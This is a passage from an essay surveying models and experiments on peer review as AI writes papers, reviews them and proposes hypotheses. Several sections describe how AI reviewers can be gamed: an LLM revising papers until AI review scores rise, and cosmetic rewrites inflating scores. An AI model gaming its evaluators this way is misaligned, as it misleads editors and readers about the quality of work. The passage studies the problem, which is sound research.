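That ceiling applies to one journal, and rejected authors can try another. In Bergstrom and Gross's numerical example, having several elite journals instead of one improves the published papers but increases the total load, especially when reviews are noisy. In the extreme case, where authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try any number of journals, they submit only the best k papers, and all of these eventually get in. Reviewing then serves only to discourage authors from submitting the rest.

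Evidence that reviews get noisier under load is mixed. At NeurIPS, disagreement between paired committees did not rise as the conference grew. At ICLR, *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that for papers built around proofs, the correlation between review scores and later citations fell from 0.55 in 2019–2023 to 0.38 in 2024–2025. Some of that fall may be an artifact, because the newest papers have had little time to collect citations. *Paper Copilot* (2025) found that ICLR's decisions became harder to predict from average scores as the conference grew, then abruptly easier in 2025. It attributes the reversal to area chairs under pressure relying more on the averages, which would make decisions more consistent without making the scores more accurate.

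The effect of more submissions on reviewers also depends on who submits them. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research community that uses LLMs. Adding researchers left reviews per active reviewer close to the starting level after ten years, because newcomers review papers too. Letting authors resubmit rejected papers raised the figure to 6.64, from a baseline of about two. If AI mainly helps existing researchers submit more often, its effect resembles that of resubmission.

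### What AI changes in the loop

Bergstrom and Gross's equations contain no term for AI, so its effects on the loop are an inference. AI can draft cover letters and reformat a rejected paper for the next journal, which lowers c, the cost of submitting. If it halved c, the example would move from the table's first row to its second. But much of c is the wait for a decision, which writing tools don't shorten, though AI reviewers could. If a journal answered in a day instead of four months, authors would send it more papers that had little chance of acceptance.

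AI may also increase the number of manuscripts, but a fall in the cost of submitting is the larger threat. Suppose authors write twice as many papers of the same average quality while the journal keeps the same number of slots. With publication still worth five times the cost of submitting and noise at 1, submissions rise by only about 13 percent, because stiffer competition discourages authors from submitting weaker papers.

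Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, found that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42 percent after ChatGPT's release, and that papers with heavily AI-generated writing accounted for nearly all of the increase. This supports the link between easier writing and more submissions, but it cannot show whether submitting became easier or authors had more manuscripts to submit.

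The reassuring result about extra manuscripts holds only if authors know their chances of acceptance, and many don't. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which the median author gave their paper a 70 percent chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 25 percent. At another conference, however, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than the review scores did. Authors seem to know which of their papers is best, but not how it compares with other people's. The model assumes they know how it compares, and overconfident authors will keep submitting papers when they would do better not to.

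Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, modeled an editor who gives promising papers more scrutiny and allocates it as well as possible, but cannot observe quality directly. The editor goes by a paper's scope, which is informative because weak researchers find ambitious projects hard to imitate. As AI makes imitation easier, the editor must demand ever more ambitious papers to tell researchers apart, and checking those papers uses up reviewers' time. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may shrink. Reviewers who volunteer because their work is useful then volunteer less. If the editor can see quality directly, making research easier never reduces verified knowledge in the model, so the harm comes from losing scope as a signal of quality.

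AI reviews would add reviewing capacity, so a journal could handle more papers without overworking its referees. They could also make review scores more or less noisy, and modelers' conclusions depend heavily on which effect they assume.

*AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral* (Liu and Tan, 2026) is optimistic about AI reviewing. It extends the model so that writing tools lower the cost of submitting, some reviewing tools add capacity, and others reduce noise in reviews. When the submission cost fell from 0.20 to 0.08, with slightly more reviewing capacity and slightly noisier reviews, the share of authors submitting rose from 53 percent to almost 100 percent, and the average quality of accepted papers fell from 0.447 to 0.346 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling capacity could not reverse the collapse, but roughly halving the variance of the baseline noise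 could.

The collapse in Liu and Tan's model depends on a change to Bergstrom and Gross's original. Liu and Tan's venue accepts a fixed share of submissions, whereas Bergstrom and Gross's journal accepts a fixed number of papers. Extra weak submissions therefore create more slots, and the competition that restrained authors in the original model largely disappears. This assumption may suit a conference that expands with demand, but it does not suit a journal with a fixed number of pages. The result is also an argument for accurate reviewing from any source. It makes AI reviewing necessary only if AI reviews are accurate enough and reviews from other sources would not be.

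*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that AI reports are pure noise. In the model, potential referees differ in how conscientious they are, and the less conscientious ones decline invitations because a real review takes too much effort. Once AI can produce a plausible report, they accept and submit one. The pool of referees grows, but the share who read the paper suddenly drops, and the editor gets more reports with less information. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, which is too pessimistic if AI reviews catch real flaws. The model is most useful as a warning that a journal cannot judge how well its reviewing works by how many people agree to review.

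AI can also make human-written reports less informative. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* models referees who save time by using AI. If they all rely on the same AI assessment, their judgments become more correlated, which reduces the effective number of judges. Bergstrom and Gross told UW News that perhaps their biggest concern was editors turning to AI because they could not find willing referees.

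### When authors can game the scores

All of this reasoning takes for granted that scores center on true quality. In Bergstrom and Gross's model a referee may be far off, but is as likely to overrate a paper as to underrate it, so averaging more scores brings the journal closer to the truth. This fails if authors can work out what an AI reviewer likes. The score then becomes

$$Y = \theta + g + \varepsilon$$

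where g is what the author gains by catering to the reviewer and ε is ordinary noise. If every paper gained the same amount, the journal could raise its cutoff and publish the same papers as before. The authors would only have wasted their time.

Review scores become less accurate when some authors gain more than others. Suppose g varies across papers with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of quality, and ε has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent across reviewers. The error in an average of n scores then has variance 1/n + 0.25. With three reviewers that is 0.58, and adding more reviewers with the same tastes cannot bring it below 0.25. Author screening also gets worse, because authors know how much effort they have put into pleasing the reviewer. Someone with a weak paper and a large g can submit with confidence, while someone with a better paper who made no such effort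 stays away.

This kind of gaming already works to some extent. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), an LLM repeatedly revised papers in response to AI reviews, and under some conditions the revisions raised the overall scores of 36 percent of 984 papers. The same model served as both reviewer and editor, which makes gaming easier than it would be against an unknown reviewer.

### When to stop working on a paper

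In the submission loop, a paper's quality is already fixed when it arrives. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, consider the earlier decision of how much work to put into a paper. They deliberately assume the best case for AI, in which LLMs save time, cost almost nothing and add no mistakes.

A project begins with a discovery phase of length s, in which the researcher forms a hypothesis, runs experiments and looks at preliminary data. She then learns the project's potential value v, and can either drop the project and start another or develop it for a time t = a + b. Here a is the time spent on work required for any publication, such as figures, formatting and submission, and b is the time spent on discretionary work that improves the paper beyond what publication requires. This discretionary work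 includes much of an author's own error correction, for example through follow-up experiments, sensitivity analyses and attempts to rule out other explanations.

Developing the project earns her v·u(t), where u is the share of the potential value that she realizes, or the paper's thoroughness. It is zero until the required work is done and then rises with diminishing returns. Over a long career she wants the highest average benefit per unit of time:

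$$\lambda = \frac{E[\,v\,u(t)\,]}{s + E[\,t\,]}$$

Here t is zero for projects she drops. The rate λ is also the value she gives up by spending another month on one paper instead of starting the next. She should therefore stop improving a paper when v·u′(t) = λ, because after that another month would add less than λ. Duede and colleagues took this mathematics from models of how a foraging animal decides when to leave one patch of food for another.

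Any time that AI saves makes the researcher's time more valuable, so λ rises. What she does next depends on which phase has become faster:

- With faster discovery, it costs less to go back and look for something better. She becomes pickier about which projects to develop and does less discretionary work on those she keeps.
- With faster required work, each paper is cheaper to finish. She publishes some projects she would once have dropped, and again develops each paper less thoroughly.
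- With faster discretionary work, her time is more valuable but an hour of checking also achieves more. The second effect always wins, and her papers become more thorough. She may publish a larger or smaller share of her projects, depending on the shape of u.

An example with equally valuable projects shows the size of these effects. Let v = 1, let b units of discretionary work yield a benefit of 1 − e^(−b), and let T be the fixed time per project, which combines discovery and required work. The researcher maximizes

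$$\frac{1-e^{-b}}{T+b}$$

The best b satisfies e^b = 1 + T + b. When the fixed time T is 3, the best b is about 1.75 and thoroughness is 83 percent. If AI cuts T to 1, the best b falls to about 1.15 and thoroughness to 68 percent.

The author's thinner papers aren't a sign of laziness, since she now finishes 2.2 times as many and her total benefit per unit of time is 83 percent higher. If science gains the same benefit, the thinner papers are worthwhile. But if the unrealized benefit of each paper represents checks she skipped, skipped checks enter the literature at four times the old rate, and referees and later researchers have to make up for them or live with the errors.

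If the fixed time stays at 3 and AI doubles the speed of discretionary work instead, thoroughness rises from 83 to 89 percent, even though she spends less time on that work (1.11, down from 1.75). If AI doubles the speed of every phase, thoroughness stays at 83 percent and she writes twice as many papers.

How thoroughly researchers work therefore depends on how much AI speeds up checking compared with discovery and paperwork. Duede and colleagues conclude that LLMs will push researchers to do "more, less well", which follows if checking speeds up less. It need not follow if AI can rerun an analysis under fifty different assumptions as easily as it can write a cover letter.

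### How much depends on the assumptions

The model treats time as the only scarce resource, which fits theorists better than astronomers, who also need telescope time. Suppose an astronomer can get telescope time for only one project every 4.75 units, the length of a project in the original example. If AI saves her two units of fixed work, she cannot use them to start another project, so she might as well spend them on the current paper. That would raise b to 3.75 and thoroughness to 98 percent. Duede and colleagues note that other inputs could be added to the model. Adding them could reverse its main prediction in fields where data or equipment limit how fast researchers can work.

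Assuming that AI adds no errors isolates the effect of speed, but real tools make mistakes that somebody has to catch. Achim cites a survey by Codreanu and colleagues in which 46 percent of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the savings checking its output. If checking used up a quarter of the two units saved in the example, the fixed time would fall to 1.5 instead of 1, and thoroughness would be 74 percent instead of 68. This calculation treats the checking as required. If researchers can publish without it, they will cut it back for the same reason they cut back other discretionary work. An error-prone tool could then do more harm than its error rate suggests, because its users would also be checking less carefully for errors.

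Duede and colleagues also hold incentives fixed in their model, which they defend as reasonable in the short run because individuals change their habits faster than institutions change their rules. Incentives seem to shape how researchers use the time they save. Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI writing in submissions increased more at business schools whose publishing had shifted after an influential list of journals launched in 2005. That shift is a sign that those schools reward publication counts. Universities could weaken the pressure to publish more by judging researchers on their best few papers.

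Authors' incentives to check their work could also weaken without any rule change. If researchers respond to AI by submitting more papers with less work in each, referees will have less time per paper, and their scores may track quality less closely. An extra month of checking would then improve a paper's chances less, giving authors another reason to skip it. Neither model includes this effect, because one holds the quality of papers fixed and the other holds the reward for thoroughness fixed. Both may therefore understate the harm that faster work could do to error correction.

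## Experiments comparing AI and human referees

Some theoretical models of AI reviewing assume that the reviews are accurate and others assume that they are noise, so they reach opposite conclusions. Experimenters have tested which assumption is closer to the truth. Some ask judges to choose between an AI review and a human review of the same paper. Others plant flaws in papers and check whether the reviewer finds them, or compare the scores and wording of thousands of reviews. The results often seem to conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things. For example, a review can be very useful to an author and still miss a fatal flaw, and an AI model can find most flaws but miss the same ones as every other model.

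### Which review judges prefer

The most favorable result for AI comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). Its human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on draft papers before they are submitted to journals. Specialists in each field choose the reviewers, who read an anonymized manuscript and write at least 1.5 to 2 pages of suggestions. The study covers all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 reviews, with ten papers receiving two each. Journals rarely get reviews this good. In a survey a week after delivery, 88 percent of the 74 authors who answered rated their review's quality high or very high.

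Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it received the anonymized manuscript and the same instructions as the human reviewers, and had no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it used a prompt designed for it and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging began and never adjusted it to raise the scores.

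GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI review with the human one. It rated both reviews from 0 to 10 and chose a winner overall and in each relevant area, out of seven possible areas such as methods, framing and the use of sources. It made every comparison twice, with the order of the reviews reversed the second time, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

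The AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons. In the other two, the winner depended on the order. King and Worthington found the AI review ahead in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, overall and in every area. Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing which review was which, and picked the AI review in 26 of the 30.

King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), claims in the matched AI reviews were judged incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5 percent), compared with 152 of 956 (15.9 percent) for the human reviews. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources.

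Critics have mostly attacked the judging. Using a judge from another company stops a model from favoring its own output, but it doesn't remove preferences that LLMs have in common. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers built on a range of models all preferred papers written by LLMs, while human annotators did not. King and Worthington anticipated part of this objection. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead when the comparison included only reviews of similar length, and when the researchers had the human reviews rewritten in AI style. But rewriting a review doesn't change which points it makes, so GPT-5.5 would still prefer Claude's reviews if LLMs tend to agree about which points are worth making.

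The human editors are an important check, but they had not read the manuscripts. The computational biologist Heng Li argues in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026) that they could not truly judge a review's scientific depth without reading the manuscript. They could see whether a review was clear, thorough and constructive, but had little way of knowing whether it had missed the paper's main problem. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. Thirty judgments is also a small sample. Even if they were independent, the true rate at which such editors prefer the AI review could plausibly be from about 70 to 95 percent.

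Erz also finds a win rate of almost 100 percent suspicious, because effects in social research are rarely so clean. A fairly innocent explanation is that a review that was slightly more thorough every time would win nearly every comparison, since a win rate measures how often one side wins and gives little information about the margin. Erz's other complaint is that almost all of the papers were quantitative, which limits how far the result generalizes. King and Worthington say the papers included purely qualitative work, but agree that extending the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences would take more evidence.

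King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what the collective effect would be if journals switched to AI reviewing. They also did not test decisions about what to publish, since rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Their result is good evidence that a strong model can give an author written feedback that is better than a well-paid expert's, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell an editor that a paper is wrong.

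### Why similar comparisons disagree

Two other comparisons from 2026 had opposite results. King and Worthington summarize a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human referees raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT. They also describe a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors, who did not know which reviews came from AI, rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above human reviews on five of seven quality criteria.

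Both findings may be right. One study looked at the substance of the points, while the other asked editors to rate the reviews, and a well-organized review can get high ratings without raising many distinct points. Authors' opinions are split too. Heng Li cites a 2026 study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Participants in a large conference pilot, however, preferred AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

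Asking experts to judge each criticism separately avoids some of these problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. GPT-5.2's reviews as a whole equaled or beat those of the top-rated human on 48.6 percent of papers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's page for the project.

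This seems to contradict King and Worthington, whose AI reviews contained far fewer incorrect claims than the human ones. The newer model may explain some of the difference, and so may the choice of human referee, because the best of several is harder to beat than a typical one. The two studies also define a mistake differently. King and Worthington counted a claim as incorrect only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. If a referee insisted on a control experiment that no specialist would consider necessary, the demand would probably pass their check because nothing in the manuscript contradicts it, but a scientist in the field would mark it as wrong.

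In the same study of *Nature*-family papers, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1 percent of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, about the same share as another human reviewer did (25.8 percent). About a quarter of the AI's points had no close counterpart in the human reviews.

Some of that coverage comes from length. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews recovered more human concerns than individual human reviewers did, but most of the advantage disappeared after controlling for review length. Someone still has to check the additional points, and an author who must answer them all spends time on the wrong ones too. Heng Li describes seeing an AI review with more than 30 bullet points. King and Worthington's judges could value a review's thoroughness without having to reply to it.

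### Who finds a planted flaw

A planted-flaw test measures error correction more directly, because the experimenter knows what the referee should find. Fiona Godlee and colleagues published such a test of human referees in 1998, and Sara Schroter and colleagues published others in 2004 and 2008. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), an early study of LLMs as referees, cites these experiments, among others, as evidence that flawed papers frequently get past human referees. The study found that the LLMs of its day caught errors at a rate comparable to people's.

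In the 2008 test, 607 human referees reviewed medical papers that contained methodological errors and found about 27 percent of the errors. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same papers to 15 LLMs, as Gomenyuk (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*. The models' training data might have included text about those papers, so the team also tested the models on randomized trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Two other LLMs marked every review against a fixed answer key without being told who had written the review.

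Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, took 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 general-science, life-science and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and added a single field-specific methodological or statistical flaw to each. Four current LLMs, two proprietary and two open-weight, reviewed the altered articles.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 contradictions into 55 papers submitted to ICLR. For example, the abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results showed 2.25. Two older open-weight models then reviewed the papers. An error counted as found only if the review identified where it was and what was wrong.

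| Test | Referees | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues' papers (2008) | 607 people | about 27% |
| Rust's team, in Gomenyuk | 15 LLMs | 53% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Hamroun | 4 LLMs | 17.0% to 60.5%, depending on the model |
| Alharbi | 2 older LLMs | 12.1%, or 22.2% when told to cross-check |

Detection rates range from 12 to 99 percent, so it makes little sense to ask how well "AI" finds flaws. The choice of model clearly matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate in Rust's test and Alharbi's models are much weaker. Instructions matter too. A single sentence telling the models to check numbers and figures against each other nearly doubled the number of errors they found. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) also tested AI reviewers on planted contradictions and attributes their high detection rates to both the choice of model and a system that makes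 the model study the manuscript closely before writing a review.

The type of flaw can matter even more. One of Alharbi's models caught about 70 percent of invalid statistical claims, but neither model caught any case in which the direction of a trend had been reversed. Rust's test used familiar errors in the design and reporting of clinical trials, such as biased allocation of patients to groups. The flaws in Hamroun's test varied from field to field, which may have made them harder to find. A journal would therefore learn most from a test that uses the kinds of papers it publishes and the mistakes its authors make.

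The share of errors that human referees found, 27 percent, can understate the share of bad papers they stop. A referee who discovers that a trial's randomization was biased may recommend rejection at once without listing the other errors. That referee has done the job but gets a low score. King and Worthington mention journal reviewers who look for a fatal flaw on page 3 so that they can stop reading. This habit probably can't explain the whole gap between 27 and 99 percent.

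Unlike human referees, LLMs don't get tired, so they can list many complaints, and a longer list is more likely to include the planted error. Studies should therefore report the number of false alarms alongside the detection rate. Heng Li accepts that spotting errors is one of AI's strengths but thinks the clinical-trial test has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, where a referee must also decide which problems matter.

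Some evidence suggests that LLMs are bad at that part of the job. Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, studied 2,000 papers from machine-learning and language-technology conferences and found that the latest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4 percent for human referees. These criticisms mostly concerned fine technical details that were not central to the paper, and an editor who receives twenty of them may overlook a fatal objection in the same review. Referees who read the appendix could still be useful, because there can be serious errors in a proof or a data-cleaning rule that nobody else checks.

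### Do the verdicts follow the paper?

Finding a flaw helps only if it changes what happens to the paper. Hamroun's models also reviewed the 200 articles without the planted flaws. Of these 800 reviews, 605 (75.6 percent) recommended major revision or rejection, although editors and referees at leading journals had already accepted the articles.

The four models differed widely around the average. One recommended major changes for 17.5 percent of the articles and another for all of them, so these two disagreed on 165 of the 200 articles. Given the average, the other two must have recommended major changes in 370 of their 400 reviews, or 92.5 percent.

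Hamroun probably goes too far in reading the harsh verdicts as false alarms. A paper accepted by *Nature* can still have serious problems, and a good referee seeing it for the first time might well ask for major changes. Referees are also used to asking for improvements before publication, so an LLM that has learned from their reports may do the same however polished the paper already is. But if a model recommends at least major revision for every intact article, its recommendation gives no information about whether an article is sound, because adding a flaw can't move the verdict into a category it is already in. Its verdicts therefore score zero for responsiveness at best, even if the text of its reviews describes the flaws perfectly.

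Other experiments found AI reviewers too generous. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared 12 LLMs with human referees on 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences. On ICLR 2025 papers, Llama-3.3-70B gave scores 1.81 points higher than people did on a ten-point scale, and GPT-5.4 gave scores 0.54 points lower. Most of the models were more lenient than people, but the differences between models were larger than the typical difference between AI and human scores.

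An editor can correct for constant leniency or harshness by moving the cutoff, but not for scores that barely depend on the paper. Alharbi's human referees gave an average of 3.4 to clear rejections and 6.8 to clear acceptances. When the two LLMs were given the papers' text without the figures, their average scores for every group fell between 7.0 and 7.2. When they were also given the figures, their scores went up and they found fewer errors.

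AI verdicts can still be informative. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) asked GPT-4o to judge papers from two 2024 finance conferences and checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44 percent more likely to be published, even after accounting for the authors' reputations. All of this predictive power came from the model's ratings of correctness and exposition, not originality and significance, and giving it a referee's guide that stressed importance did not help. GPT-4o is an old model, and journals' decisions are an imperfect measure of quality, but the results fit Turner's view that AI can do much of the work of improving papers while people decide what deserves publication.

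### How alike AI reviews are

These experiments all examine the quality of individual reviews. Baumann and colleagues studied how the variety among reviews changes when LLMs write many of them. They analyzed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, including the roughly one in five that the detection study had labeled as AI-generated. They also had AI agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude write new reviews of 60 of the papers.

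Baumann and colleagues compared reviews using text embeddings. An embedding model turns each review into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things in similar language get similar lists. The similarity of two reviews is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. The researchers measured similarity between different reviews of the same paper and between reviews of different papers. The second measure detects stock criticisms that a reviewer makes whatever the paper says.

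In the real ICLR reviews, fully AI-generated reviews of different papers were slightly more alike than other reviews were, with an average similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467. If both sets of similarities are roughly bell-shaped, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The gap between AI reviews and reviews written without AI could be larger, because some of the other reviews were written with AI help.

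The simulated reviews were much more alike than the human reviews. For the same paper, average similarity was 0.882 for AI reviews and 0.811 for human reviews. By the same conversion, two AI reviews would be more alike than two human reviews about 85 percent of the time. Across different papers, average similarity was 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. One stock phrase appeared in Claude's reviews for 21.7 percent of papers, and GPT-5.1's most common phrase appeared in its reviews for 13.3 percent. No phrase appeared in the real ICLR reviews for more than 1 percent of papers.

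The simulation probably overstates the effect in practice, because each model worked within the same agent design every time. Referees who use AI at a real conference choose different models and give them different instructions, which keeps some variety. But a journal that adopted one official AI reviewer would be more like the simulation.

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether AI reviewers' scores correlate with each other (at 0.49) because they are all accurate. If so, the scores should predict a conference's decisions well, but they did worse than human scores. When one accepted and one rejected paper were compared at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half, and the higher average AI score 71.0 percent of the time. The comparison covers 8,015 papers that had at least one human and one AI review.

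This test favors the human scores. Human reviews were far more common at the conference, so a paper's average human score may often combine more reviews, which makes it less noisy. The chairs who made the decisions also read the reviews, and some may have given less weight to those that looked AI-generated. If chairs follow the human scores, those scores will predict the decisions even if they are wrong. The result is evidence against the idea that AI reviewers agree because they judge papers more accurately, but it can't measure how much less accurate they are.

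AI scores were also easy to raise. When Baumann and colleagues had an LLM rewrite papers without improving the science, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. For comparison, human referees in Alharbi's sample from the same conference scored clear acceptances 1.4 points above borderline papers. Such gains distort decisions when some papers gain more than others. The rewritten papers were also 6.5 percent more similar to each other than the originals, which is a drawback even if every paper's score rises equally. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers deliberately, and Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, presents this as a problem for AI reviewing tools in general.

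### Does similar text mean similar judgment?

Baumann and colleagues treat the similarity of reviews as a sign that AI reduces the diversity of perspectives in peer review. This inference is less secure than their measurements, because embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. Human reviews, for example, had a similarity of 0.811 within a paper and 0.470 across papers. Referees of the same paper often disagree about whether to accept it, but their reviews have similar embeddings because they discuss the same method and experiments.

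Comparing the embeddings of two reviews can be a poor way to measure how much the second one adds. If one referee writes that the proof of the main theorem is correct and another writes that it is incorrect, their sentences would probably have very similar embeddings, but an editor would learn a great deal from the disagreement. Two referees might also make the same objection, one in a terse sentence and the other in a page of algebra, so that their reviews look diverse even though the second adds little.

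Baumann and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with only the sections on weaknesses and questions. The difference between AI and human reviews grew, so boilerplate summaries don't fully explain it. But the stock phrases they found were mostly generic questions, such as how a method handles some difficulty, and these appear in the sections they kept. An LLM might use the same phrase to ask about a real gap in one paper and an imaginary one in another.

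The overlap figures for *Nature*-family papers suggest that comparing wording exaggerates the loss of variety, at least when an AI review is added to human ones. That study compared the criticisms themselves, alongside experts' ratings, and found that no human reviewer had made a quarter of the AI's points. But it compared AI with people. A second AI reviewer adds no further variety if it makes the same new points as the first and misses the same points that humans raised.

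An editor needs a second referee who catches what the first one missed. Diversity of judgment has no value by itself, since two referees who flipped coins would often disagree too.

### What a second referee adds

Suppose an AI referee finds 60 percent of the serious flaws in a journal's papers, close to the rate for Hamroun's best model, and the editor adds a human referee who finds 27 percent, the rate in the 2008 test. If their misses are independent, both miss a given flaw with probability 0.40 × 0.73 = 0.29, so together they find about 71 percent of the flaws.

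The editor could instead add another AI model that also finds 60 percent. If the two models' misses have correlation r, the probability that both miss a flaw is

$$0.4^2 + r \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.16 + 0.24\,r$$

If the two models missed flaws independently, together they would find 84 percent of them, many more than the AI and the human find together. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.55, they find 71 percent, so the second model adds no more than a human who finds less than half as many flaws. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, though on a different task.

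If better models each found 95 percent of flaws, the correlation between their misses would have to reach about 0.72 before a human became a more useful addition than a second AI. Even then, adding the human would catch only about one more flaw in a hundred than the first AI alone. The calculation also assumes that the human's misses are independent of the AI's, which may overstate the human's contribution because some flaws are hard for everyone to see.

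So King and Worthington's result and Baumann and colleagues' concerns can both be right. An author who wants comments on a draft can reasonably use the strongest model available, even if it gives thousands of other authors similar comments. That similarity does matter to an editor who relies on several referees to catch each other's mistakes, unless the models make very few mistakes. The 27 percent figure also isn't a reason to keep human referees as they are, because a human who misses most flaws adds only a little protection.

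The 15 models in Rust's test reviewed the same papers for the same errors, so a list of which model missed which error would let researchers measure r instead of guessing it. Adding the 607 human referees' results for the shared papers would show whether people catch the errors that the models miss.

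## Experiments on AI-generated hypotheses and analyses

Referees can only judge ideas that somebody has developed, and scientists now ask AI systems which ideas to develop. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When looking for a research direction, these scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose one. Once they had a specific question, they usually gave it to ChatGPT to refine or evaluate. According to OpenAI's web summary of the study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, 68 percent of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. They had all joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so the share among scientists in general is probably lower.

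In Kitcher's example, chemists did worse when they all followed the same good advice. AI could narrow the range of ideas a real field tests, depending on how varied its proposals are and which ones people test.

### Ideas that look original one at a time

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto published *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a blind comparison of human and AI research ideas. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or scored a mixture of human and LLM ideas without knowing which were which. The LLM's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. But the LLM had generated 4,000 ideas on each topic to find its best ones, and only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The judges saw a few of the remaining ideas, so their scores could not reflect the repetition.

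In the 2025 follow-up, the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, and each spent more than 100 hours on the work. New judges then scored the resulting papers blind. The scores of the LLM ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, erasing the LLM's lead and reversing it on several measures. Apparently, an idea can look original before it is tested because nobody has yet discovered why it doesn't work.

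*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, explains that scoring ideas one at a time misses repetition, because a thousand ideas may each differ from everything in the literature and still follow a handful of templates. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets and found that the AI ideas were less varied in all five. Most of these ideas were for products and businesses rather than science, and both models are now very old.

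### What newer models propose

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, suggests that the repetition depends on the type of model. The researchers extracted the central puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and removed passages that gave away the preprint's hypotheses. They then asked 26 LLMs to propose hypotheses. Each preprint's authors received five of these to rate, and 6,749 scientists supplied usable ratings.

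Models that answer immediately proposed very similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, covered a wider range and differed more from each other. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether that range was wider or narrower than the range of human hypotheses. They found no evidence that models from the same company were especially alike, so a field would not necessarily get more varied hypotheses by using models from several companies. The models they name all predate 2026, and they measured variety by the similarity of text embeddings, which has the same weaknesses here as it does for reviews.

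Every model, including those that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses even less often than people, who seldom propose them. A null hypothesis states that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training text, since journals mostly publish positive findings. This matters for error correction because a scientist would challenge an accepted claim that A affects B by proposing that it has no effect. A researcher who tests the hypothesis that A affects B can still find that it doesn't, but the models may fail to suggest retesting a claim that everyone believes.

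Even a varied list of proposals can lead to a narrow set of tests if scientists choose the familiar ones. The scientists in this study were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. They rated such ideas less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and how likely an idea seemed to be true influenced their choices far more than how novel it seemed.

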